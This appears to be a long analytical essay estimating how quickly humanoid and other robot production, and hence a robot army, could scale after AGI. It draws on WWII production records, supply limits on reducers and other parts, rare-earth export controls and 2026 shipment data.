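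Treating equal weight as equal capacity is doubtful. Before the war, a pound of aircraft cost 30 to 40 times as much to make as a pound of car, according to an essay by Brian Potter excerpted in *How the US manufactured 300K airplanes for WWII in five years* (2024). Some of that difference came from making aircraft by hand in small numbers, but weight can still be a very poor measure of capacity.

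Readers raised the same problem in *Once robots can do physical jobs*, a discussion of Todd's estimate on LessWrong. A humanoid has many more motors and joints than a car, so each kilogram needs more machining. One reader suggested assuming twice the work per kilogram, and Todd agreed. Another pointed out that people would still want cars. If only half the car plants converted and each kilogram took twice the work, the total would fall to about 210 million robots a year. Todd had also seen a suggestion that batteries for a billion robots a year would take ten times the world's present lithium output.

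Comparing factories by floor space suggests a larger correction. Denain and Rivière estimate that a humanoid factory makes about as many robots per square foot as a car factory makes cars. If so, the world's car plants could make 80 to 90 million robots a year, a tenth of Todd's figure. *AI 2027* also assumes that a robot takes up as much capacity as a car. But Denain and Rivière's estimate relies on the production target of a single robot plant that still makes very few robots.

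None of these corrections would rule out a large robot army. Even if Todd's total were 100 times too high, factories would still make 8.4 million robots a year. An army that received one in twenty of them would match the US active-duty headcount in about three years. When such an army could exist therefore depends much more on how soon factories reach a few million robots a year than on how many they could eventually make.

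A reader with manufacturing experience, commenting on Todd's post, guessed that mass production of humanoids would take 20 years. The reader wrote that car plants rely on whole regions of suppliers and shut down when one part is missing, and compared humanoids to surgical robots and chip-making machines, which people still build largely by hand. However, those machines sell in small numbers at very high prices, so manufacturers haven't had much reason to mass-produce them. American aircraft were in a similar position in 1939. According to *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, a chapter of the US Army Air Forces' official history, the industry worked by hand until 1940 and had switched to mass production by 1942.

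### Kokotajlo's reply

Kokotajlo answered Todd on LessWrong by imagining a war like World War II in which everyone thinks humanoid robots are the key to victory. From a brief look at the data, he judged that combat aircraft output had risen tenfold in one to two years and then roughly doubled each year. He inferred that robot output might grow about tenfold a year "for a couple years", and suggested that it could rise from 10,000 a year to a billion in five years.

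Those two statements contradict each other. Growing from 10,000 to a billion in five years requires tenfold growth every year, while two years of tenfold growth followed by annual doubling would take 12 years to get there. Todd roughly agreed with Kokotajlo about a world without superintelligence, but noted that five years of tenfold growth "sounds like a lot" and that wartime industry hadn't quite managed it.

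The difference between the growth estimates matters less for an army than for the world economy. If robot output grew tenfold every year and the armed forces received one robot in twenty, they would have as many robots as the US has active-duty troops early in the fourth year. If growth slowed to doubling each year after the first two years, they would reach that number in the sixth. The estimates therefore differ by about two and a half years on when an army of that size could exist, compared with seven years on when production would reach a billion robots a year.

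Kokotajlo expected much faster growth with a superintelligence in charge and governments waiving red tape. After studying the records of companies such as Tesla and Boston Dynamics, it might need a week to plan how to refit existing factories and six months to get them making a million robots a year. He guessed that output would reach a billion a year within about a year of superintelligence, about 80 times the rate in *AI 2027* after the same time.

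Todd thought a fivefold speed-up from superintelligence was plausible. That would shorten the five-year path to one year and the 12-year path to nearly two and a half. Kokotajlo's estimate of a billion robots within a year therefore requires either a human baseline of five years of tenfold growth or a speed-up of about twelvefold. Kokotajlo would probably accept the larger speed-up, since he called estimates based on human industry and a factor of about five a lower limit on how fast superintelligence could go.

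Another participant asked whether modern robots might differ from cars more than wartime aircraft did. The reply was that cars and humanoids share most of their basic parts, including batteries, motors and sensors, and that neither has to be built in a clean room. The reply concerned robots just good enough for factory and construction work, which might have to stay plugged in, work at half speed on some tasks and wear out after a year. Unlike infantry, they wouldn't need to hike through wilderness for 48 hours or ford rivers, so the argument supports fast production of robot workers better than fast production of robot soldiers.

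### How fast American output grew

Kokotajlo's brief look can be checked against the Army Air Forces' statistics in *Aircraft and Equipment*. The table gives total deliveries of bombers and fighters from American factories, plus some from Canadian plants that the United States paid for.

| Year | Bombers and fighters | Times previous year | Heavy bombers alone | Times previous year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
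| 1940 | 2,883 | – | 61 | – |
| 1941 | 8,540 | 3.0 | 318 | 5.2 |
| 1942 | 23,414 | 2.7 | 2,615 | 8.2 |
| 1943 | 53,367 | 2.3 | 9,524 | 3.6 |
| 1944 | 73,903 | 1.4 | 15,173 | 1.6 |

From 1940, combat aircraft production took a little over two years to grow tenfold, slightly longer than Kokotajlo's estimate. Only heavy bomber production came close to growing tenfold in a single year, and it started from 61 aircraft. Crawford and Cook's *Procurement* (1952) gives the value of everything the War Department bought, from tanks to food. Quarterly deliveries almost quadrupled in the fastest 12 months, which ended in the third quarter of 1942.

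Aircraft counts understate the growth in production because the aircraft were getting bigger. By weight, production in 1944 was 45 times that of 1940, multiplying by an average of 2.6 each year, according to *The Production Record*, another chapter of the official history. Floor space grew perhaps twelvefold and the workforce perhaps sixteenfold, so much of the gain came from better methods. At Boeing's Seattle plant, the labour needed to build a B-17 bomber fell from 35,400 hours in January 1943 to 18,600 a year later.

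Annual warplane production grew about a hundredfold in the five years from 1939. The same growth would take robot output from 10,000 a year to about a million, which is a thousandth of Todd's figure. If output started at the 200,000 humanoids a year that Denain and Rivière expect by the end of 2027, it would reach about 21 million a year.

### Converted factories and new ones

The wartime build-up also started earlier than people tend to remember, with Britain and France placing large orders with American aircraft companies from 1938. *Expansion of Aircraft Production* suggests that their money brought the production peak forward by as much as a year. President Roosevelt called for 50,000 planes in May 1940, but companies and Congress spent the summer arguing over profits and taxes. Seven weeks after Congress voted $400 million for 4,000 planes, the War Department had signed contracts for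 33.

New factories took much longer to add significant output than expansions of old ones. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, none of the new combat-aircraft plants authorised after June 1940 had produced a plane. The government signed contracts in February and March 1941 for bomber plants at Omaha, Tulsa, Kansas City and Fort Worth. They delivered 579 aircraft in 1942 and 5,159 in 1943. In December 1942 they were still running at a fifth of capacity or less, and the Army didn't expect full operation until late 1943, more than two and a half years after the contracts.

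This roughly supports the 30-month wartime schedule behind the six months of building in *AI 2027*, but not the idea that car plants simply switched to aircraft. Existing aircraft companies did most of the production through the first year of the war. Ford built its bombers at Willow Run, a huge new plant in Michigan, which delivered 24 in 1942, 1,291 in 1943 and 3,991 in 1944. Even with its resources, Ford started later than most aircraft companies because car-making methods proved hard to adapt.

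Car companies contributed heavily to engine production, but often in new buildings. Thorpe's *The American Warfare State* lists the Buick and Dodge plants in Chicago as new construction. In September 1940, officials persuaded Ford to build an aircraft-engine plant near Detroit, and *Time* magazine warned that the plant was unlikely to be in production before the following August.

Tanks followed a similar pattern, though more quickly. In August 1940 the Army agreed to a new government-built plant, the Detroit Arsenal, which Chrysler would run, and the first tank was ready the next April. Michiganology's *Arsenal of Democracy* reports that the plant delivered its 2,000th tank a year after that and made 907 in December 1942 alone. Crawford and Cook count 25,000 tanks delivered nationwide in 1942 and 29,500 in 1943.

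Smaller firms did more of the actual conversion, as subcontractors. Until the government restricted civilian production, many preferred to supply their usual customers, including the car industry. After Pearl Harbor they had little choice. In *Converting Industry* (1942), a speaker tells state representatives that many plants "must be converted or they must quit". Subcontractors eventually made about 30% of American airframes by weight.

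So the wartime record is evidence about building new plants with car companies' help at least as much as about converting old ones. It is therefore a less direct guide to Todd's scenario, but not necessarily a reason for pessimism, because Denain and Rivière found that manufacturers can now convert or build some plants in well under a year.

AI could also remove one of the main wartime delays, the shortage of experienced managers. *The Production Record* cites a study that found this shortage was among the main limits on how fast companies could expand. The five leading airframe companies grew from an average of 3,500 employees each at the end of 1938 to more than 100,000 five years later, and they had to find managers for the new workers. A company with AGI could copy its best AI manager, but it would still have to wait for machine tools.

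### New designs took longer

Most of the aircraft that American factories mass-produced were already flying, or nearly so, when the expansion began. By March 1940 the government was willing to sell Britain and France its latest models, including the B-17, B-24 and B-25 bombers. The B-29, a larger and newer bomber, reached volume production much later. Factories delivered 3 in 1942, 92 in 1943 and 1,161 in 1944.

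The B-29 is probably the better comparison for a robot soldier, unless AGI arrives after armies have settled on a design. According to *The Production Record*, manufacturers built the bomber so hastily that its real testing took place in combat. An army might accept such haste in a desperate war, but probably not in peacetime.

Even proven aircraft needed constant changes. Stopping an assembly line for each change would have reduced output too much, so factories kept making standard models and sent many of them to separate modification centres. At their peak, these centres employed more than 45,000 people, who added guns, armour and radios or adapted planes to desert and arctic conditions. Robots could receive new software without going to a modification centre, but better armour or a new sensor would still require physical work. The number of robots leaving the factory could therefore be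 noticeably higher than the number ready to fight.

### Six surges compared

To look for a more general pattern, Denain and Rivière compared how fast yearly output of six products grew before and after a demand shock (a sudden, large rise in demand). The last two columns of the table are calculated from their figures. The final column starts from 200,000 humanoids a year at the end of 2027 and applies each product's growth rate after the shock for three years.

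| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Speed-up | Humanoids a year by end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25× | 2.8× | 2.2 | 4.4 million |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57× | 4.47× | 1.7 | 18 million |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32× | 1.91× | 1.4 | 1.4 million |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1× | 4.65× | 4.7 | 20 million |
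| World FPV drones, Ukraine war | 1.11× | 1.32× | 1.2 | 0.5 million |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | About 1× | 1.7× | 1.7 | 1 million |

In the cases they consider most comparable, the shock multiplied the growth rate by 1.4 to 2.2. This range excludes rubber, which took four years to grow from almost nothing into an industry, and first-person-view (FPV) drones, which are small drones that a pilot steers through an onboard camera. Applying the same speed-up to robots gives a doubling time of 5 to 8 months for four-legged robots and 10 to 16 months for mature types such as drones and robotic arms.

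For humanoids, Denain and Rivière assume that growth will already have slowed to a doubling every nine months, or a factor of 2.5 a year, by the end of 2027. A demand shock would raise this to a factor of 3.5 to 5.5 a year. Three years of such growth from 200,000 humanoids a year gives about 9 to 34 million, and they put the range at roughly 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030. Four-legged robots could reach 15 to 60 million.

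The top of the range for humanoids looks too high given this evidence. Reaching it would require output to grow more than fivefold every year for three years, and none of the six products grew that fast. Denain and Rivière's method assumes that a shock speeds up an industry by the same proportion regardless of how fast it was growing before. American tanks are the only test of this assumption, because no other product was already growing quickly. If robot output instead grew at the rates these products reached, the range would be 0.5 to 20 million, as shown in the table's last column.

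Three of those results are lower than the 3.2 million humanoids a year that doubling every nine months would produce without any shock. The surges in shell and Soviet tank production are poor models for an industry that starts out growing faster than they ever did. The lower end of Denain and Rivière's range, about 10 million, requires production to grow by a factor of around 3.7 a year, which is between the rates for American fighters and tanks. That seems reasonable for a very large shock, though their separate count of factories and parts suggests somewhat lower numbers.

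FPV drone production grew much faster in Ukraine than in the world as a whole. *Industrial Scaling*, an online account of the country's drone industry, puts Ukrainian output at a few thousand in 2022, more than two million in 2024 and four million in 2025. Small workshops could start making them without purpose-built factories, which is much harder for humanoids. A robot force made up mostly of small drones could therefore grow far sooner than one designed to replace infantry.

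### Would demand for robots be stronger than war?

Denain and Rivière are unsure whether their cases are an optimistic or pessimistic guide to robot production. Billions of people do physical work, so the market for machines that could replace them might be far larger than any wartime order. Todd suggests that early sellers could keep 90% to 99% of the price as profit. Investors would also expect the demand to last. By contrast, aircraft companies in 1940 feared that peace would leave them with unneeded factories, and the government paid 89% of the $3.84 billion invested in aircraft plants.

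On the other hand, a wartime government could force changes that high profits alone can't bring about. It could stop civilian car production, allocate scarce materials and push companies to share work with other firms. In 1940, Hamilton Standard told the Air Corps that it wanted to keep its monopoly on one type of propeller and had no interest in bringing in other firms. A company that made a scarce robot part might reason the same way, and in peacetime nobody could easily overrule it. Car companies would also have a reason to hold back, because every plant that switched to robots would make the remaining cars more valuable.

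Todd thought incentives and coordination were probably stronger in the war than they would be in a commercial robot boom. But the government would be one of the customers for a robot army. If it considered the robots urgent, it could use wartime powers as well as the profit motive, and production might expand faster than with either alone.

The armed forces could also take a larger share of robot production. Suppose output starts at 200,000 robots a year and grows at the rates Denain and Rivière derive from past surges. If the armed forces receive one robot in twenty, their robots would match America's active-duty headcount 3.2 to 4.1 years after the shock. If they receive half, it would take 1.8 to 2.3 years. Any delay between AGI and capable robots would add to these times.

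## Counting factories, workers and parts

Past surges show how fast output can grow under pressure but not what would limit robot production, so Denain and Rivière made a second estimate based on what a scale-up would physically require. They assumed unlimited money and demand, then looked for what would run out first.

### Building and refitting factories

Much of the time needed to open a robot factory is spent installing precision machines, checking that they are accurate enough, developing the production process and training staff. Tesla's car plant in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Denain and Rivière think 6 to 9 months is about the best Chinese builders could manage for a robot plant, though 10 to 12 is more usual. In most Western countries a new plant takes two years or more.

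A Western company could save time by refitting a car plant, which takes 6 to 10 months. Ford's Louisville plant, with 3 million square feet of floor, took 8 to 10 months to switch from combustion to electric vehicles. Refitting helps less in China, where companies can build a new plant just as quickly.

Tesla is now trying such a refit for robots. It removed the Model S and Model X lines from its factory in Fremont, California, to make room for its Optimus humanoid. The removal took 46 days, according to Auto24's *Tesla розібрала свій автозавод у Фремонті* (2026). Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) describes the installation of the first robot lines, and early production had begun by 21 October. Owens (2026), in *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*, reports that the line could eventually make a million robots a year, but that Elon Musk expected it to take "a year, maybe longer" to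 reach that rate. Tesla's October update gave no production target, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target* (2026).

Judging by Fremont, 6 to 10 months is a realistic time to refit a plant and build the first robots. If full output takes another year, the conversion takes 18 to 22 months in all. On Tesla's second-quarter earnings call, according to a transcript from AllMind AI, Musk attributed the slow start to the lack of a supply chain for Optimus. He said a company making electric cars can buy wheels and windshields from existing suppliers, but Tesla has to make many of the robot's parts itself or help suppliers get started.

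### Twenty plants, or one?

To estimate how many plants the world would need, Denain and Rivière started from RoboFab, a 70,000-square-foot humanoid factory owned by the company Agility. RoboFab makes 150 to 500 robots a year and has a target of 10,000. They assumed it could make about 60% of the target, or roughly 0.09 robots per square foot each year. At that rate, making ten million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet, or 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas.

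Building those plants would take about 40,000 workers. Running them would take another 40,000 if they needed as few people as battery plants, or up to 120,000 if they were more like car plants. RoboFab plans to employ 500 people. If they made 6,000 robots a year, or 12 each, making ten million a year at that rate would take more than 800,000 workers, though larger plants should be more efficient. Even 800,000 is far fewer than the 20 million Americans who learned new jobs during the Second World War, and most of the staff could train while the plants were being built.

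The estimate of floor space is much shakier. RoboFab now makes only a twelfth to a fortieth of the output that the calculation assumes, but Tesla expects to make far more in its space than the calculation would suggest. In the year to March 2026, Tesla made about 50,000 vehicles other than the Model 3 and Model Y, a figure that includes Cybertrucks as well as the S and X. It now plans to make a million robots a year where the S and X lines stood. That is at least 20 robots for every car those lines made, while Denain and Rivière assume about one. The old lines may have been running well below capacity, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

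Tesla aims to make ten million robots a year at its next robot plant, in Austin, according to StatementDog's *特斯拉 (TSLA) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a Chinese transcript of the same earnings call. That one site would match the 20 plants in the estimate. Tesla has barely begun to make these robots, so its targets may prove far too optimistic. But if they are even partly right, floor space is a minor problem compared with the supply of parts.

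### Reducers

The reducer, the precision gearbox between a robot's motor and its joint, is the part most likely to run short. Electric motors spin fast but with little turning force, or torque, while a robot's joints have to move slowly and lift heavy limbs. With a 100-to-1 reducer, a motor spinning 3,000 times a minute turns the joint 30 times a minute, with nearly 100 times the torque after friction losses. *The Humanoid Actuation Report* (humanoid.guide, 2026) gives typical ratios of 50 to 160 for arms and only 5 to 10 for legs. A low ratio lets an outside force turn the joint, so a leg can give a little when the foot hits the ground.

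Denain and Rivière divide the world's yearly output of each type of reducer by the number a fairly simple humanoid needs. The strain wave figure in the third column is calculated from their other numbers.

| Type of reducer | World output a year | Number per humanoid | Humanoids a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary (heavily loaded joints such as thighs) | 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal (common in elbows) | 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
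| Strain wave (tight spaces such as wrists) | 12 million | 12 | 1 million |

A robot needs all three types of reducer, so the scarcest ones limit the total to about 500,000 humanoids a year, roughly 30 times the number made in 2025. This assumes that nobody else buys any reducers. If makers of factory arms and other machines kept half the supply, the limit would fall to 250,000. Redesigning robots to use whichever type was available would raise the limit to only about 770,000, based on 17 million reducers and 22 per robot.

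Four-legged robots compete with humanoids for the same parts. The world now makes enough planetary reducers for 750,000 four-legged robots a year, at four reducers each, if humanoids used none. Denain and Rivière expect the world to be making about 200,000 humanoids and 500,000 four-legged robots a year by the end of 2027. Together they would need 3.2 million planetary reducers a year, slightly more than the world now makes. To meet that demand, reducer makers will have to expand soon even if AGI is a long way off, so any later scale-up would start from a larger supply.

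Reducer production should be feasible to expand. Reducers must be accurate to within micrometres, a looser tolerance than the nanometres computer chips require, and they don't have to be made in a clean room. Chinese firms have entered the business, accept lower profits than their Japanese rivals, and work closely with the companies that assemble the robots. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 on current plans, enough for 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year. They think that after a demand shock it could grow 10 to 30 times, enough for 5 to 15 million a year. Growing thirtyfold in three years means roughly tripling every year, which is between the wartime growth rates of American fighter and tank production.

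### What runs short next

More reducers alone wouldn't get the world to ten million robots, because several other parts have limits that aren't much higher. The last column of this table, calculated from the limits in Denain and Rivière, shows how much supply would have to grow to make 12 million humanoids a year, the rate that *AI 2027* reaches for robots of all kinds.

| Part | Humanoids a year from present supply | Four-legged robots a year | Growth needed for 12 million humanoids |
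|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 | 750,000 | 24 times |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | – | 24 times |
| Strain wave reducers | 1 million | 1.5 million | 12 times |
| Torque sensors | 1.25 million | 2.5 million | 10 times |
| High-resolution encoders, which measure a joint's position | 1.25 million | 2.5 million | 10 times |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million | – | 8 times |
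| Ball screws and lead screws, each | 2.5 million | – | 5 times |
| Motion controllers | 3.75 million | 7.5 million | 3 times |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million | 10 million | 3 times |

If only reducer output grew tenfold, the supply of torque sensors and encoders would still limit production to 1.25 million humanoids a year. The true limits for these parts are probably higher, because many manufacturers don't publish their output. Cameras, bearings and wiring are so plentiful that even a hundredfold increase in robots wouldn't strain the supply.

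More investment should ease most of these shortages. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* puts actuators, the units that move a robot's joints, at 40% to 60% of the cost of its parts. McKinsey expects suppliers to invest more as demand for humanoids grows. But suppliers have to anticipate that demand, because a reducer plant that opens in 2030 can't supply parts for robots made in 2029.

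### Do robots need good hands?

These ceilings are for a simple humanoid whose hands aren't very dexterous. Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators in each hand, and Denain and Rivière warn that similar designs could at least triple the number of reducers per robot. If the number rose from 22 to 66 and all the extra reducers were strain wave gears, each robot would need 56 of those gears, and present supply would be enough for only about 210,000 robots a year. The total could be even lower, because finger gears are much smaller than the ones most suppliers are set up to make.

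Robots may not need such hands to build an economy. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5*, Binder sorted the tasks in the occupations that a self-expanding robot economy would depend on and found that only a third involve movement and manual dexterity. People remotely controlling robots with simple grippers have done a wide range of household and tabletop work, and people who have lost their arms farm and weld with two-fingered hooks. The main exception in factories is threading loose cables through a machine, which people still do almost entirely by hand.

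The roboticist Rodney Brooks is more pessimistic. He argues that today's humanoids won't learn human dexterity because they lack anything like the 17,000 touch sensors in the skin of a human hand. Binder agrees that robot hands are worse but thinks this hardly matters for production, since a factory can bolt a welding torch onto a robot.

An army could bolt on a gun in the same way. But soldiers also clear jammed weapons and bandage the wounded, and police officers search pockets and handcuff people who are struggling. Robots that completely replaced soldiers or officers might therefore need the hands that factory robots can do without, and manufacturers could then build fewer of them from the same supply of reducers.

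### What the world could make by the end of 2030

Denain and Rivière combine the limits on factories and parts in a scenario with a demand shock at the end of 2027. Companies would spend much of 2028 building capacity, leaving about two years of production at full speed. The table gives yearly production rates at the end of 2030.

| Robot | Looks achievable | Plausible | A stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
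| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | Above 15 million |
| Four-legged robots | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

Building five to ten million humanoids would require reducer makers to expand aggressively and several rounds of factory construction to finish on time. Building more than 15 million would take unusual luck and probably robots with simple hands. Drones don't need reducers or special factories, so their output could rise within the first year. It would be limited mainly by the supply of propellers, which are easier to make than reducers, and possibly by chips.

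Even humanoid output in the plausible range wouldn't produce a large army by 2030 unless the armed forces got a big share. If output grew smoothly from 200,000 a year to between 5 and 10 million, factories would make 4.5 to 7.5 million humanoids over the three years. If the armed forces got one in twenty, they would have about 220,000 to 380,000. At the same growth rates, the number of military humanoids would match America's active-duty headcount 3.9 to 4.6 years after the shock, or 2.2 to 2.5 years after it if the armed forces got half of the robots. These dates are slightly early because growth would be slow in 2028 and faster afterwards.

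There would be far more drones. Five percent of 100 million drones a year is 5 million a year, or nearly four for every American on active duty.

### Why AI 2027 is faster

In *AI 2027*, production reaches 12 million robots of all kinds a year only twelve months after superintelligence. Denain and Rivière's plausible ranges for humanoids and four-legged robots, added together, would also pass that rate by the end of 2030. The forecasts differ mainly in how long the scale-up would take.

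If all 12 million robots were as hard to make as humanoids, production would have to grow sixtyfold, from 200,000 a year to 12 million. At the growth rates implied by 5 to 10 million humanoids a year in 2030, that would take 38 to 46 months, compared with 12 months in *AI 2027*. Superintelligence would have to speed up production by a factor of between three and four, less than the factor of five that *AI 2027* assumes relative to wartime conversion. But most of the building in the scenario happens in the six months after the special economic zones open in mid-2028. Measured from then, the required speed-up is a factor of between six and eight, which is more than the scenario assumes.

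Denain and Rivière assume ordinary human managers, so AI direction could explain part of the gap. *The Industrial Explosion*, by Davidson and Hadshar, gives factors for AI-directed workers that roughly indicate how much. The table adjusts the growth rates above by these factors and by the smaller gains that have better experimental support.

| Gains from AI direction | Output multiplied by | Months saved | Share of the gap |
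|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Hadshar's factors, equipment for everyone | 12 | 23–28 | 80–90% |
| The same factors, today's equipment | 6 | 17–20 | About 60% |
| Smaller gains, equipment for everyone | 4 | 13–15 | About half |
| Smaller gains, today's equipment | 2.3 | 8–9 | About 30% |

Delays and part shortages would again reduce these savings. But a superintelligence might do better than these factors by redesigning robots to avoid scarce parts. If it found a good way to make joints without precision reducers, the tightest limit on robot production would no longer apply.

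The other missing factor, robots that build robots, probably explains much less. Denain and Rivière expect it to matter only after the first few rounds of production. Plants making ten million robots a year would need fewer than a million workers, and companies could hire that many people. Robots would save more time by speeding up construction and the supply of parts, but few robots would exist in the first year.

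Binder's model in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* offers a useful check. Robots do all the work in it, yet it still takes about four years to reach 20 million robots. Extending the 5 to 10 million path by a year and adding up the output gives 13 to 28 million humanoids by the same point. Binder also compared the two estimates and found them broadly similar in the early years. The match is partly coincidence, since Binder's baseline lets new factories start work immediately, but it suggests that replacing the workforce with robots doesn't speed up those years very much. The difference could become enormous later, with hundreds of millions of robots by year eight if equipment runs day and night, at which point energy and metals would be harder to supply than robots.

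Some of the gap is unrelated to AI. Kokotajlo suggested to Todd a tenfold yearly growth rate for a wartime effort without superintelligence. At that rate, output would rise from 200,000 to 12 million in 21 months, about half the time implied by the count of factories and parts. Someone who thinks *AI 2027* is too fast may therefore disagree with it about ordinary factories as much as about superintelligence.

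### Magnets, batteries and chips

All these ceilings are based on a single world market in which any factory can buy any part. That simplification is reasonable for batteries, because the world makes about 2 billion kilowatt-hours of them a year. If each humanoid carried 2 kilowatt-hours, 12 million humanoids would use about 1% of that supply. But a single company can still run short. Tesla, for example, reports that battery packs are the main limit on how many vehicles it can make.

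Chips make up only 5% to 10% of the cost of a humanoid's parts, according to Evidence Engineering's *Humanoid Robots in 2026*. But a robot can't work without them, and Tesla is in the early stages of building its own chip plant in Austin because it is worried about future supplies of logic and memory chips.

Magnets are a more serious problem for countries other than China. The strong magnets in robot motors use rare-earth metals, and China refines more than 90% of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Since April 2025, Chinese exporters have needed a licence for each sale of seven of these elements, including dysprosium and terbium, which help magnets stay strong when a motor gets hot. Evidence Engineering reports that in spring 2025 Musk blamed these controls for directly limiting Optimus production, long before Tesla was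 trying to make a million robots a year.

China announced much wider controls in October 2025, then suspended them after a trade deal with the United States. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension by only two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026) reports that the suspended rules also cover lithium battery technology and industrial diamonds. Toolmakers use industrial diamonds to cut and grind hard materials, so a shortage could make reducer production harder to expand outside China too.

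China's export rules are stricter for an American robot army than for an American robot company. China bans exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to US military users. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) confirms that this ban stayed in force in November even as China extended a pause on other controls. The Pentagon might therefore have to pay for separate mines, refineries and magnet plants while civilian companies kept buying from China. If, for example, a third of the world's reducers were available for the Pentagon's robots, the present ceiling of 500,000 humanoids a year would fall to about 170,000.

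China's army would have none of these problems, and its suppliers could open new factories in about a third of the time Western suppliers need. Even if both countries reached AGI in the same month, China could probably build a large robot force first.

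## Current robot output and market forecasts

Chinese manufacturers shipped more than 97% of the world's humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026). Total shipments are still small, but any scale-up would start from this level.

### Output by type of robot

Denain and Rivière estimate how many robots of each type the world made in 2025 and how fast production had grown since 2022.

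| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

Four-legged robots already do inspection, security and surveillance work. Chinese manufacturers sell basic models for about $1,600, more than 90% less than the American company Boston Dynamics charges. The robotic arm industry is much older, and its production grows slowly, though growth sped up in the 2010s as Chinese manufacturing expanded.

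The doubling time for humanoids is the shortest in the table but also the least reliable, because going from a few hundred robots a year to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million. Most buyers also want humanoids for research or marketing, since most of the machines can't yet do much useful work. That demand could run out long before sales reach the millions. Still, Denain and Rivière give the trend some weight because humanoid production has grown faster than that of many products at a similar stage, and companies have barely begun to invest in highly automated production lines.

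If these trends continued, the world would have about 75 million humanoids in 2031, three times the number of four-legged robots. If humanoid production doubled every ten months instead of every six, there would be only a few million.

### Humanoid shipments in 2026

Market researchers agree that humanoid shipments grew very quickly in the first half of 2026, but they disagree about how many robots were shipped. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) compares counts from the research firms Smart Analytics Global and Counterpoint Research with one from a Chinese industry alliance. Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) reports a fourth count, from the research firm IDC.

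| Who counted | First half of 2026 | Compared with first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | 3.7 times |
| Counterpoint Research | Over 22,000 | Nearly 4 times |
| IDC | Nearly 25,000 | 5.3 times |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance (Chinese makers only) | Over 30,000 | – |

Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as a humanoid. Robotics Insider describes the G2, made by the Shanghai company AgiBot, as a humanoid torso on a wheeled base, so a count that required legs would leave it out.

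The disagreement between the counts matters little for estimating the lag. The highest count is about 1.6 times the lowest, or two-thirds of a doubling. If output doubles every six months, using the highest count instead of the lowest would shift the estimated date of a robot army by about four months.

Counterpoint Research has since counted more than 16,000 humanoids shipped in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). The third-quarter rate equals about 64,000 a year, roughly an eighth of what the present supply of reducers would allow. Shipments averaged about 11,000 a quarter in the first half, so they have recently been doubling about every eight months. This fits Denain and Rivière's expectation that growth would slow, though one quarter is a short period to judge by.

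It also supports their forecast of 200,000 humanoids a year by the end of 2027. Output would only need to double every ten months from the third-quarter rate to reach that. If it kept doubling every eight months, it would reach about 250,000 a year.

### Makers' targets and deliveries

The table compares five makers' shipments with their targets. The third-quarter figures for the three Chinese companies are the market shares in Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) multiplied by a total of 16,000.

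| Maker | Shipped in 2025 | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 | Target or planned capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | Over 5,000 | 9,700 | About 4,600 | "Tens of thousands" in 2026 |
| Unitree | Over 5,500 | Over 7,000 | About 4,200 | – |
| UBTECH | – | About 1,000 | About 3,200 | 5,000 of its Walker S series in 2026 |
| Figure | A few hundred at most | Under 650 | Under about 800 | – |
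| Tesla | A few hundred at most | Under 650 | Under about 800 | A million a year at Fremont |

The 2025 figures for the American companies Figure and Tesla come from the research firm Omdia, as reported by Fortune (2026). Neither company was among the top five sellers in 2026, so each must have shipped fewer robots than the fifth-place company.

AgiBot makes far more humanoids than it did in 2025, but its output has been flat during 2026, at about 5,000 every three months. It had made about 5,000 in total by the end of 2025, 10,000 by March and 15,000 by June. The total reached 20,000 by September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). The Shanghai government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) describes AgiBot as achieving "production of 15,000 humanoid robots" in June. That figure is the company's total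 to date, though a reader could easily mistake it for one month's output.

AgiBot's executives expected to ship tens of thousands of robots in 2026, tech360.tv reported in January. At its present pace, the company will ship about 19,000, so it may fall just short of 20,000, the minimum for "tens of thousands". It has been shipping nearly every robot it makes, so either production capacity or demand could be limiting its shipments.

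More than half of the industry's growth in the third quarter came from UBTECH, which shipped three times as many humanoids as in the first half. Counterpoint Research (2026) reports that UBTECH had raised its 2026 target for the Walker S, which it sells mainly to factories, from 2,000–3,000 to 5,000. But the third-quarter jump came with a new series of lifelike robots designed to interact with visitors, so it is weak evidence that UBTECH will meet its Walker S target.

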